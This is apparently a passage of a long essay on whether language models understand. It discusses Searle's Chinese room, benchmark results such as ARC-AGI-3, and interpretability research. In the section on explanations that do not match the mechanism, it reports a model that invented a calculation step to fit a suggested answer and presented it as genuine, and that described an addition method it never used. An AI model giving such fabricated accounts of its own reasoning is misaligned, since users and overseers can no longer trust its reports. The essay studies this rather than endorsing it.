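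Newer models still had the original problem in April 2026. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They took the sudden drop as a sign that the models were relying on brittle shortcuts, because they expected real reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also point out that a constant error rate leads to a sharp collapse, so a sudden drop is consistent with either shortcuts or real reasoning. Their finding that improvement on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others is better evidence for shortcuts. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so it doesn't show whether the latest models fail in the same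 way.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams designed for people may not show whether a language model understands a subject. A few questions are enough to test whether a pupil understands haiku, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it might pass the exam without understanding the subject. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

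Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples of the concept, produce its own and edit others. The average failure scores were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. Because a model could get half the yes-or-no recognition questions right by guessing, the researchers doubled the error rate for that task, so a score of 0.55 means the models got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong.

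In another test, each model produced an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate conversation, whether the example fit. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its example about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. Reasoning training may not cure the problem, though, because o3-mini did slightly worse than average when the models wrote and marked their own answers to exam-style questions.

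Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but it is hard to say how much worse than people the models were, because the study didn't report giving people the same questions. Some of the marking also depended on judgment, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias. Every model in the study dates from early 2025 or before, so the failure rates are a poor guide to models released in late 2026. The point about exams still applies to newer models, though, and is a reason to be careful with their high scores too.

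### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but it took Isaac Newton to explain why with a law that also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. Then they gave it a new task, estimating the force on each planet, with a limited number of correct answers to learn from. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

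F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers looked for the formula that best fitted the network's estimates. For one set of solar systems, it made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Other sets produced different formulas, all of them nonsense. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

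The researchers also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the estimates were poor, although the models had been trained on a lot of physics text. But the researchers hadn't told the models that the numbers were forces, so the models first had to work out what the numbers represented.

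A further experiment, with the board game Othello, gave a more mixed result. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves had learned a good deal about the board but did not represent it accurately. They tended to confuse different positions if the same moves were legal in both. Yet after a little more training, one of them could tell which colour had more pieces about 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a similar network with no earlier training on games.

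Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the failure with orbits on the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which the network treated as unrelated symbols. It had to discover for itself that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also limited how far back the network could look. A planet's next position depends only on its last two:

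next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given a long history of positions fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did. A network given only the most recent positions developed an internal representation of the force, as in Newton's theory.

This was an easier problem, with one planet and a sun of constant mass, and the researchers limited the network's memory because they already knew the physics. But if a few design changes are enough for a network to learn such laws, the original failure is poor evidence that programs in general lack something they would need to learn them.

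### What can a failure show?

These failures are evidence about functional understanding, which a system can have in some subjects and not in others. They don't show that a model lacks understanding in Searle's sense. The man in the Chinese room would pass all these tests if they were in Chinese, and he would pick words that rhyme without knowing what they meant.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object to treating such abilities as all or nothing. They accuse Shojaee and colleagues of inferring from failures on large puzzles that reasoning models don't think. *The Illusion of Thinking* concludes only that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity, though its title suggests the stronger claim. Keller and Eisenmann's main point still holds, because people vary in these abilities too, and nobody concludes that a person who loses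 track of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi cannot reason.

They also describe a case in which researchers misidentified what a model was missing. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. Predicting what the person will think is inside requires recognising that their belief is false. The psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to notice that the person would now see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that language models probably can't represent other people's beliefs. Other researchers later found that many of these errors disappeared if the story spelled out that people can see into a transparent bag, so the errors came at least partly from the model's failure to infer this.

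Someone who thinks general intelligence requires understanding could accept all this and say that present models have some functional understanding but not enough. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect progress to stop, because engineers may be able to give models more of it. Failures would support the necessity premise only if they persisted while models improved at other things.

### ARC-AGI-3

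The ARC-AGI tests look well suited to finding such a failure. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the series to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar visual puzzles, so that memorised knowledge would be of little use. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games whose rules and goal the player has to work out by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

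In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puzzled researchers at OpenAI, which developed the model. It had just proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, yet it was failing at games that ordinary people could play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the fix. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed its history when it grew too long. No leading model had got past the first level of one game in the official tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. At least part of its apparent inability to learn came from losing earlier information, which the engineers could fix without retraining the model.

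OpenAI's next models did much better in both kinds of test:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects. GPT-6 Astra's run in that setup cost $26,000. The 70.3% for GPT-6 Astra's successor is an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

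The difference between the columns led to a dispute over what had passed the test. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's higher score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages its memory. The choice of harness clearly matters, and quoting only the 99.9% hides its effect. But the title overstates the case, because the same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, and six months earlier no model had reached 1%. The feasibility of AGI depends on the whole system that people can build. A harness that helps a model remember what it has tried is a reasonable part of that system, though one that contained solutions to the games would be cheating.

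Others besides OpenAI are also making progress. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of a public competition on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 91.25% on puzzles that entrants could not see in advance, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. All the winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection.

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean a model is reliable at everything else. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that users were reporting flaws in GPT-6.2 Astra within days. Still, ARC-AGI-3 was a good candidate for a task that machines could not do without understanding, and a model got a perfect score on it within about eight months of its release.

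### Longer tasks and new theorems

Much human work takes longer than an ARC-AGI-3 game. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. It estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach a working month, about 160 hours, in another nine months.

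Most employers would not accept a system that succeeds only half the time, and software tasks suit AI systems unusually well because a program can test whether an answer works. METR also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but that evidence is weaker because they are hard to score. Still, the record doesn't show the kind of slowdown we would expect if the necessity premise were true.

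*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can do research calculations in theoretical physics. The researchers wrote 50 problems and kept them unpublished, so that no model could have memorised the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Some of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the errors were in their own solutions.

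These were well-defined problems, and finding a good problem is a large part of research. But models have also settled questions that specialists had worked on for decades. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could be substantially faster, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. They had made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network, where the known methods take about n³ steps.

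*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions, with methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The result matters because so much theory depended on the assumptions, but the practical gain is tiny. Even for a list of a trillion numbers, n^0.0008 is only about 1.02, so the new 3SUM method would save about 2% of the steps, all else being equal.

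### Clever Hans and better tests

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers still lack good ways to measure what machines can do. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which, like AI, can't explain how they do things. As a caution, she cites a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic.

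A horse called Clever Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right only when he could see someone who knew the answer. People tensed slightly as the taps neared the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he had learned to stop when they relaxed. Nobody was cheating. Pfungst had to vary the conditions to discover what Hans was doing, because no number of correct answers would have revealed it.

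The failure studies apply this lesson to language models by changing the size of a puzzle or asking a model to use a concept as well as define it. The successes need the same scrutiny, because an exam score may reflect memorised questions, a complaint Landgrebe and Smith make about software benchmarks. *TheoPhysEval* guards against that by using unpublished problems. The refutation of the 3SUM assumption is harder still to dismiss, because nobody knew the proof, so the model could not have got it from a human hint or an answer in its training data. The model presumably built on techniques it had learned from people, as mathematicians do.

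Mitchell's point is a good reason not to generalise from proofs to other tasks. A person who can prove a famous conjecture can almost certainly fill in an online form, but the same may not be true of a machine. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

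The successes also have two possible explanations. Machines may be able to do this kind of work without understanding, in which case the necessity premise is false for mathematics, physics and a good deal of programming. Or the premise may be true and the models may have some understanding. Performance tests can't settle which is right, and Searle and his critics would disagree about it whatever the scores were. But neither explanation supports the claim that AGI is out of reach because programs don't understand. Either a lack of understanding has not stopped machines from doing difficult intellectual work, or programs can have whatever understanding that work requires.

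That person could still argue that the rest of human work is different. Perhaps understanding becomes necessary when nobody can check the answer quickly, or when the job is to decide which question to ask. We currently have the least evidence about these cases. That person would also have to explain why they require understanding when finding a new proof does not.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Whether a model counts as AGI depends on the definition. There is a good case that a model that proves open conjectures meets the looser description of AGI on OpenAI's home page. The company's charter sets a higher standard, and an October 2026 EconoTimes report points out that the ARC scores do not settle whether GPT-6 Astra meets it. OpenAI also published no result for the model on GDPval, its own test of tasks from paid occupations.

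Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would be hard to meet because it allows no gaps, and GPT-5 had a large gap in long-term memory. A harness that keeps notes may partly make up for this, though it is debatable whether notes count as memory. AI systems do not seem to meet the stricter definitions yet, but they are much closer than when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote.

Some forecasters expect artificial general intelligence very soon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It also forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding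 up research at one leading company. If that estimate is wrong, or if faster research runs into other bottlenecks, the forecast dates will be too early.

Grace and colleagues reported a more cautious forecast in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two questions should have had similar answers. The same researchers might well give earlier dates now, because the survey is three years old and its date for the first question was already 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey.

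Neither forecast uses the Chinese room argument as evidence. The AI Futures Project could be wrong because companies run short of computing power, or because skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other human work. Searle could be right about understanding in either case.

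## Is there anything like understanding inside systems that perform well?

Performance tests can't settle whether a model that proves a theorem understands anything. Researchers can learn more about functional understanding by looking inside the model for structure that corresponds to the subject matter. If they find it, someone could still hold that general intelligence requires functional understanding, but that would no longer be a reason to think machines can't have general intelligence.

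### Reading a network, then changing it

A neural network turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of stages called layers. These numbers are the network's internal activity. To find out whether the activity contains some piece of information, researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to extract it. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it, so researchers also alter the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

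Kenneth Li and colleagues did both in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using a network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, turning over any line of the opponent's discs they trap. The researchers trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games. It received only lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of a board. After training, about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. It did almost as well when the researchers left out of its training every game that began with one particular opening move, so it wasn't just repeating memorised games.

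A probe classified each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26% on a network with random parameters. The researchers then altered the activity so that the probe's output would match a different board, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on that board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activity was left alone. The method worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce.

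Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler description of the internal board in 2023. The network mainly records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. This is an efficient way to play Othello because the same rules then work for both players.

### Intermediate steps in a language model

Othello is a small game with known rules, and an LLM's subject matter is much harder to define. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They built a substitute for parts of the model from 30 million components called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced how the features influenced one another in the substitute, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activity in the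 original model.

In one example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorised association alongside the two-step reasoning.

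In another example, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to work across languages, and 20 of them were active for all three questions. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. Searle's man has nothing like these shared features, because what he knows in English has no connection to the Chinese symbols he handles.

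Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones. Even in those cases, they explained only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not how much of the model's work depends on them.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a different way to read a model's activity, which the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, sets out in detail. The researchers measured how a small change in activity at one layer affects the activity at the final layer, for the current token and later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

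J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

The researchers multiply a layer's activity by J, a large table of numbers, and convert the result into word scores. This gives a list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce at some point. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that this method picks out.

When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in its J-space, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" there changes the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and the same replacement changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model were using a list of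 ready-made answers, the researchers would have had to change each one separately. The model seems to identify the country once and use the result to answer each question, which is much closer to functional understanding than using such a list would be.

The researchers also tried removing the J-space's contents. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. In a related test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. So fluent writing is poor evidence of functional understanding, because a model can write fluently after losing the activity it needs for reasoning.

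Anthropic was studying its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model from outside Anthropic. The method is also incomplete, since it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### Do single neurons have clear jobs?

Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute because individual neurons, the small units that do much of a network's computing, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this picture is mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project he had started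 at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

He attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job. Some apparent mixtures make sense once you know their history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence.

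Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

Anthropic published similar findings in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still do different things on different occasions. For example, one neuron contributes the name "John" both for the Gospel writer and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

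Even if most neurons are readable, a model needs a great many of them to process each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. A researcher could know what each of those neurons did and still not know how they worked together.

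Labels can also mislead. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single pattern of activity that made a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. A researcher who tried only one strength might have thought the pattern stood for only one task.

A neuron with one clear job is not in itself evidence of understanding, since a thermostat also has a part with one clear job. Functional understanding depends on how the parts work together, and it could exist in a network whose individual neurons nobody could interpret. Interpretable neurons mainly help researchers find out whether a network has functional understanding.

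### Patchworks

Some of the mechanisms found in these systems look more like a collection of tricks than a grasp of a subject. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model gets the right answer without using the carrying method that children learn.

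This is an odd way to add, but it is still a general procedure, the kind that Levesque argued any small rule book must contain. The model has also learned to use it where no sum is written out. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

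Othello-GPT's internal board is also less tidy than the first results suggested. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, reported that the network works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. For example, one rule might mark certain discs as flipped if a player has just moved to a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. A person would learn one rule for flipping discs and apply it everywhere. Vafa and colleagues found that such networks confuse positions that have the same legal moves, which also suggests that the networks learn little beyond what the training task rewards.

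Akarsh Kumar and colleagues gave an example of the same worry in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared two small networks that draw virtually identical pictures of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site bred new ones from the networks that drew them. The researchers trained the other in the usual way, by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Changing a single parameter in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the skull in ways that had nothing to do with its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's disorganised structure a "fractured entangled representation".

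They suspect that large models have the same problem, which would make it harder for them to generalise, be creative and keep learning. The skull networks don't establish this, because each was tiny and learned only one picture. Nothing about learning a single skull would lead a network to represent mouths separately from eyes, but training on millions of faces might. The swaps of Texas for California and of France for China are evidence that large models organise at least some of their knowledge better than the skull networks did.

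A patchwork that handles new cases is a form of functional understanding, but probably a lesser one than a single rule that covers every case. A patchwork would also help explain why models can do very well on some tasks and then fail on a slightly altered version, since the altered version may fall in a gap between two patches.

### Explanations that do not match the mechanism

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but it had not used that method. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add in a different way, so there was no reason for its explanation to match its method.

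In a worse case, the researchers gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate. They also gave it an answer that a person had supposedly worked out by hand. The model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that led to it, then presented the steps as an ordinary calculation. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its calculation to fit.

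Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, separates three things that people tend to lump together when they judge whether somebody understands:

- **Coherence** is whether the explanation hangs together.
- **Grounding** is whether the explanation correctly predicts what will happen when someone acts on it.
- **Competence** is whether the chosen actions work.

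He tested LLMs on two technical tasks. The first was making compiled programs run better, where the models could observe little of what determined the result. They were competent more often than they were grounded, by 31 percentage points. The second was choosing the settings for a machine learning program, where they could observe much more, and the gap reversed: they were grounded more often than competent, by 30 points. Their explanations were coherent in both tasks.

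The difference between the two jobs, 61 points, has a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91, so its size is very uncertain. The jobs also differed in ways other than how much the models could observe, and he doesn't claim that observability caused the difference. But his distinction is useful because it shows why neither a good explanation nor a good result guarantees the other.

He argues that understanding also requires an agent to act *because of* what its explanation says. Written explanations often fail this test, as the addition example shows. The internal steps sometimes pass it, since the model's answer about Dallas did depend on its Texas features. Researchers may have to rely more on internal evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing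 out its reasoning.

People also explain themselves badly, as English speakers do when asked how they order adjectives. A false explanation is evidence that a model doesn't know how it does something, but not that it can't do it.

### Philosophical readings

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein draw on this kind of research in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) to argue that LLMs meet the main conditions of several theories of what makes an internal state represent something. Othello-GPT's activity, for example, carries information about the board, which is enough on some theories. Others require the relations among internal states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, and the network's internal states for the squares are related much as the real squares are. Still others require the state to have acquired a function through selection or learning, and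 training preserved the internal board because it helped to predict moves.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether LLMs have beliefs and desires, which would require stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence that LLMs have such dispositions is inconclusive, so a model could represent Texas without believing or wanting anything.

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), distinguish three grades of understanding. On their account, a model has conceptual understanding if it has an internal feature that unites the different ways something can appear, such as the French and Chinese words for "small". It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does when discs flip. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection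 of separate facts with a mechanism that produces them all.

There is a good example of the last grade in a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. It learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 is 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the possible sums. At first it memorised these and got the others wrong, but much later in training it got nearly all of them right. Inside, they found that it had turned each number into angles, and combined them with rules from trigonometry such as

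cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Nobody programmed the network to use angles. They suit the problem because a full turn around a circle brings you back to the start, just as counting past 113 does.

Beckmann and Queloz don't think this makes LLMs like people. A model often runs several mechanisms for the same task in parallel, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas, and a principled mechanism may compete with shortcuts. This helps explain why the evidence is so mixed, since a model can have a principled mechanism for a subject and still give an answer that comes mainly from a shortcut.

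The writer Andy Masley (2026) goes further in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*. He relies on Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences, and access consciousness, which is having information available to many parts of the mind at once, so that one can report it and reason with it. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on either kind. Where they do, he says, they depend on access consciousness, which current models can replicate. He takes no position on whether models have experiences.

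The J-space experiments give him some support. The model can use the J-space's contents for many tasks and can report them, and it can hardly reason in several steps without them. Anthropic concludes that the J-space appears to support the functions of access consciousness, but says its experiments do not show that the model has experiences.

Masley compares the word "think" to "lift". Before there were machines, only people and animals lifted things, but nobody now objects that a forklift doesn't really lift a crate. Searle could answer that understanding, unlike lifting, requires more than producing the right result. The comparison therefore won't convince anyone who shares Searle's view of understanding, but it does clarify the disagreement, because the two sides can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it understands.

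### Is the internal map only more syntax?

A defender of Searle can accept all these experiments. Suppose the man in the room runs Othello-GPT by hand. Some of the numbers on his scratch paper encode the positions of discs, but he doesn't know this because he has never heard of Othello. The researchers know it because they trained their probe on boards they could already see. If they change some of his numbers, he will write down moves that suit a different board, still without knowing that there is a board.

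On this view, researchers who look inside a system of symbols find only more symbols, and the researchers themselves supply the label "Texas". A road map is about Texas only because people made it and use it that way, and nobody inside the machine reads the symbols as people read a map. When researchers change some symbols and get a different answer, they show that one set of symbols causes another. Searle accepted that a program's symbols cause its next step, but he held that they have no other powers.

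This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that finding a map proves understanding in Searle's sense. It is also right that structure alone doesn't settle what a map is about. If you rotate an Othello board 180 degrees and rename the squares to match, every rule still holds, so nothing in the network settles which corner of a real board is which, or whether the discs are plastic, pixels or imaginary.

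Critics can answer, as they did about the robot, that some labels work better than others. The researchers predicted "Sacramento" by treating certain features as standing for California. An LLM's features are also causally connected to California through the writing of people who have been there. That may be enough for philosophers who explain meaning by causal connections, though not for Searle.

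The reply also seems to apply to brains. Neuroscientists have found cells in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is in a particular part of its enclosure. The neuroscientists supply the labels for these cells too, and each cell only causes others to fire. Searle would say that the rat differs from the computer because its brain produces consciousness, so its map means something to the rat whether or not any scientist finds it. His distinction would then depend on consciousness, and it would be irrelevant that both maps consist of parts acting on parts. Whether researchers find structure inside a network would therefore not be evidence for or against his view.

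### What would be left for understanding to do?

By Searle's argument, neither Othello-GPT nor a program that has only memorised games understands Othello. But if a game follows a sequence of moves that is new to both, Othello-GPT will almost always produce a legal move, while the memorising program will produce none. The difference comes from Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, which Searle would classify as syntax. So syntax in his sense includes whatever makes one program better than another at handling new situations.

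A language model's output is fully determined by arithmetic and the random numbers the model uses to choose among likely words, so nothing else is needed to explain why it answers as it does. Researchers have explained only a little of what happens in large models, but the part they haven't explained consists of the same arithmetic. If Searle is right that the arithmetic isn't understanding, then understanding plays no part in anything a language model does, including proving theorems.

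In that case, a lack of understanding can't stop a program from doing more. A program will fail at a task if its arithmetic is wrong for the task, and a program with different arithmetic might succeed. To argue that understanding is indispensable, someone would have to name a human ability that no feasible arithmetic could match, and Searle didn't name one.

Understanding may still play a causal role in people, and their functional understanding may even depend on their conscious experience. But Othello-GPT acquired its internal representation of the board through training, and a machine that gets the same structure in another way can use it without the experience.

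Some writers define AGI as requiring understanding. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) uses "AGI" to mean strong AI in Searle's sense, a system with genuine understanding that can address any problem. If Searle is right, no machine could be an AGI in this sense just by running a program. Even a program that did everyone's job would not qualify, though its lack of understanding would make little difference to the people it replaced.

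A lack of *functional* understanding could hold machines back, and the fractured skull gives us more reason to worry about that than the Chinese room does. Kumar and colleagues think that the way a network learns affects how well it organises information. If they are right, the remedy is to find better ways of training networks. The Picbreeder skull is an example of a well-organised network.
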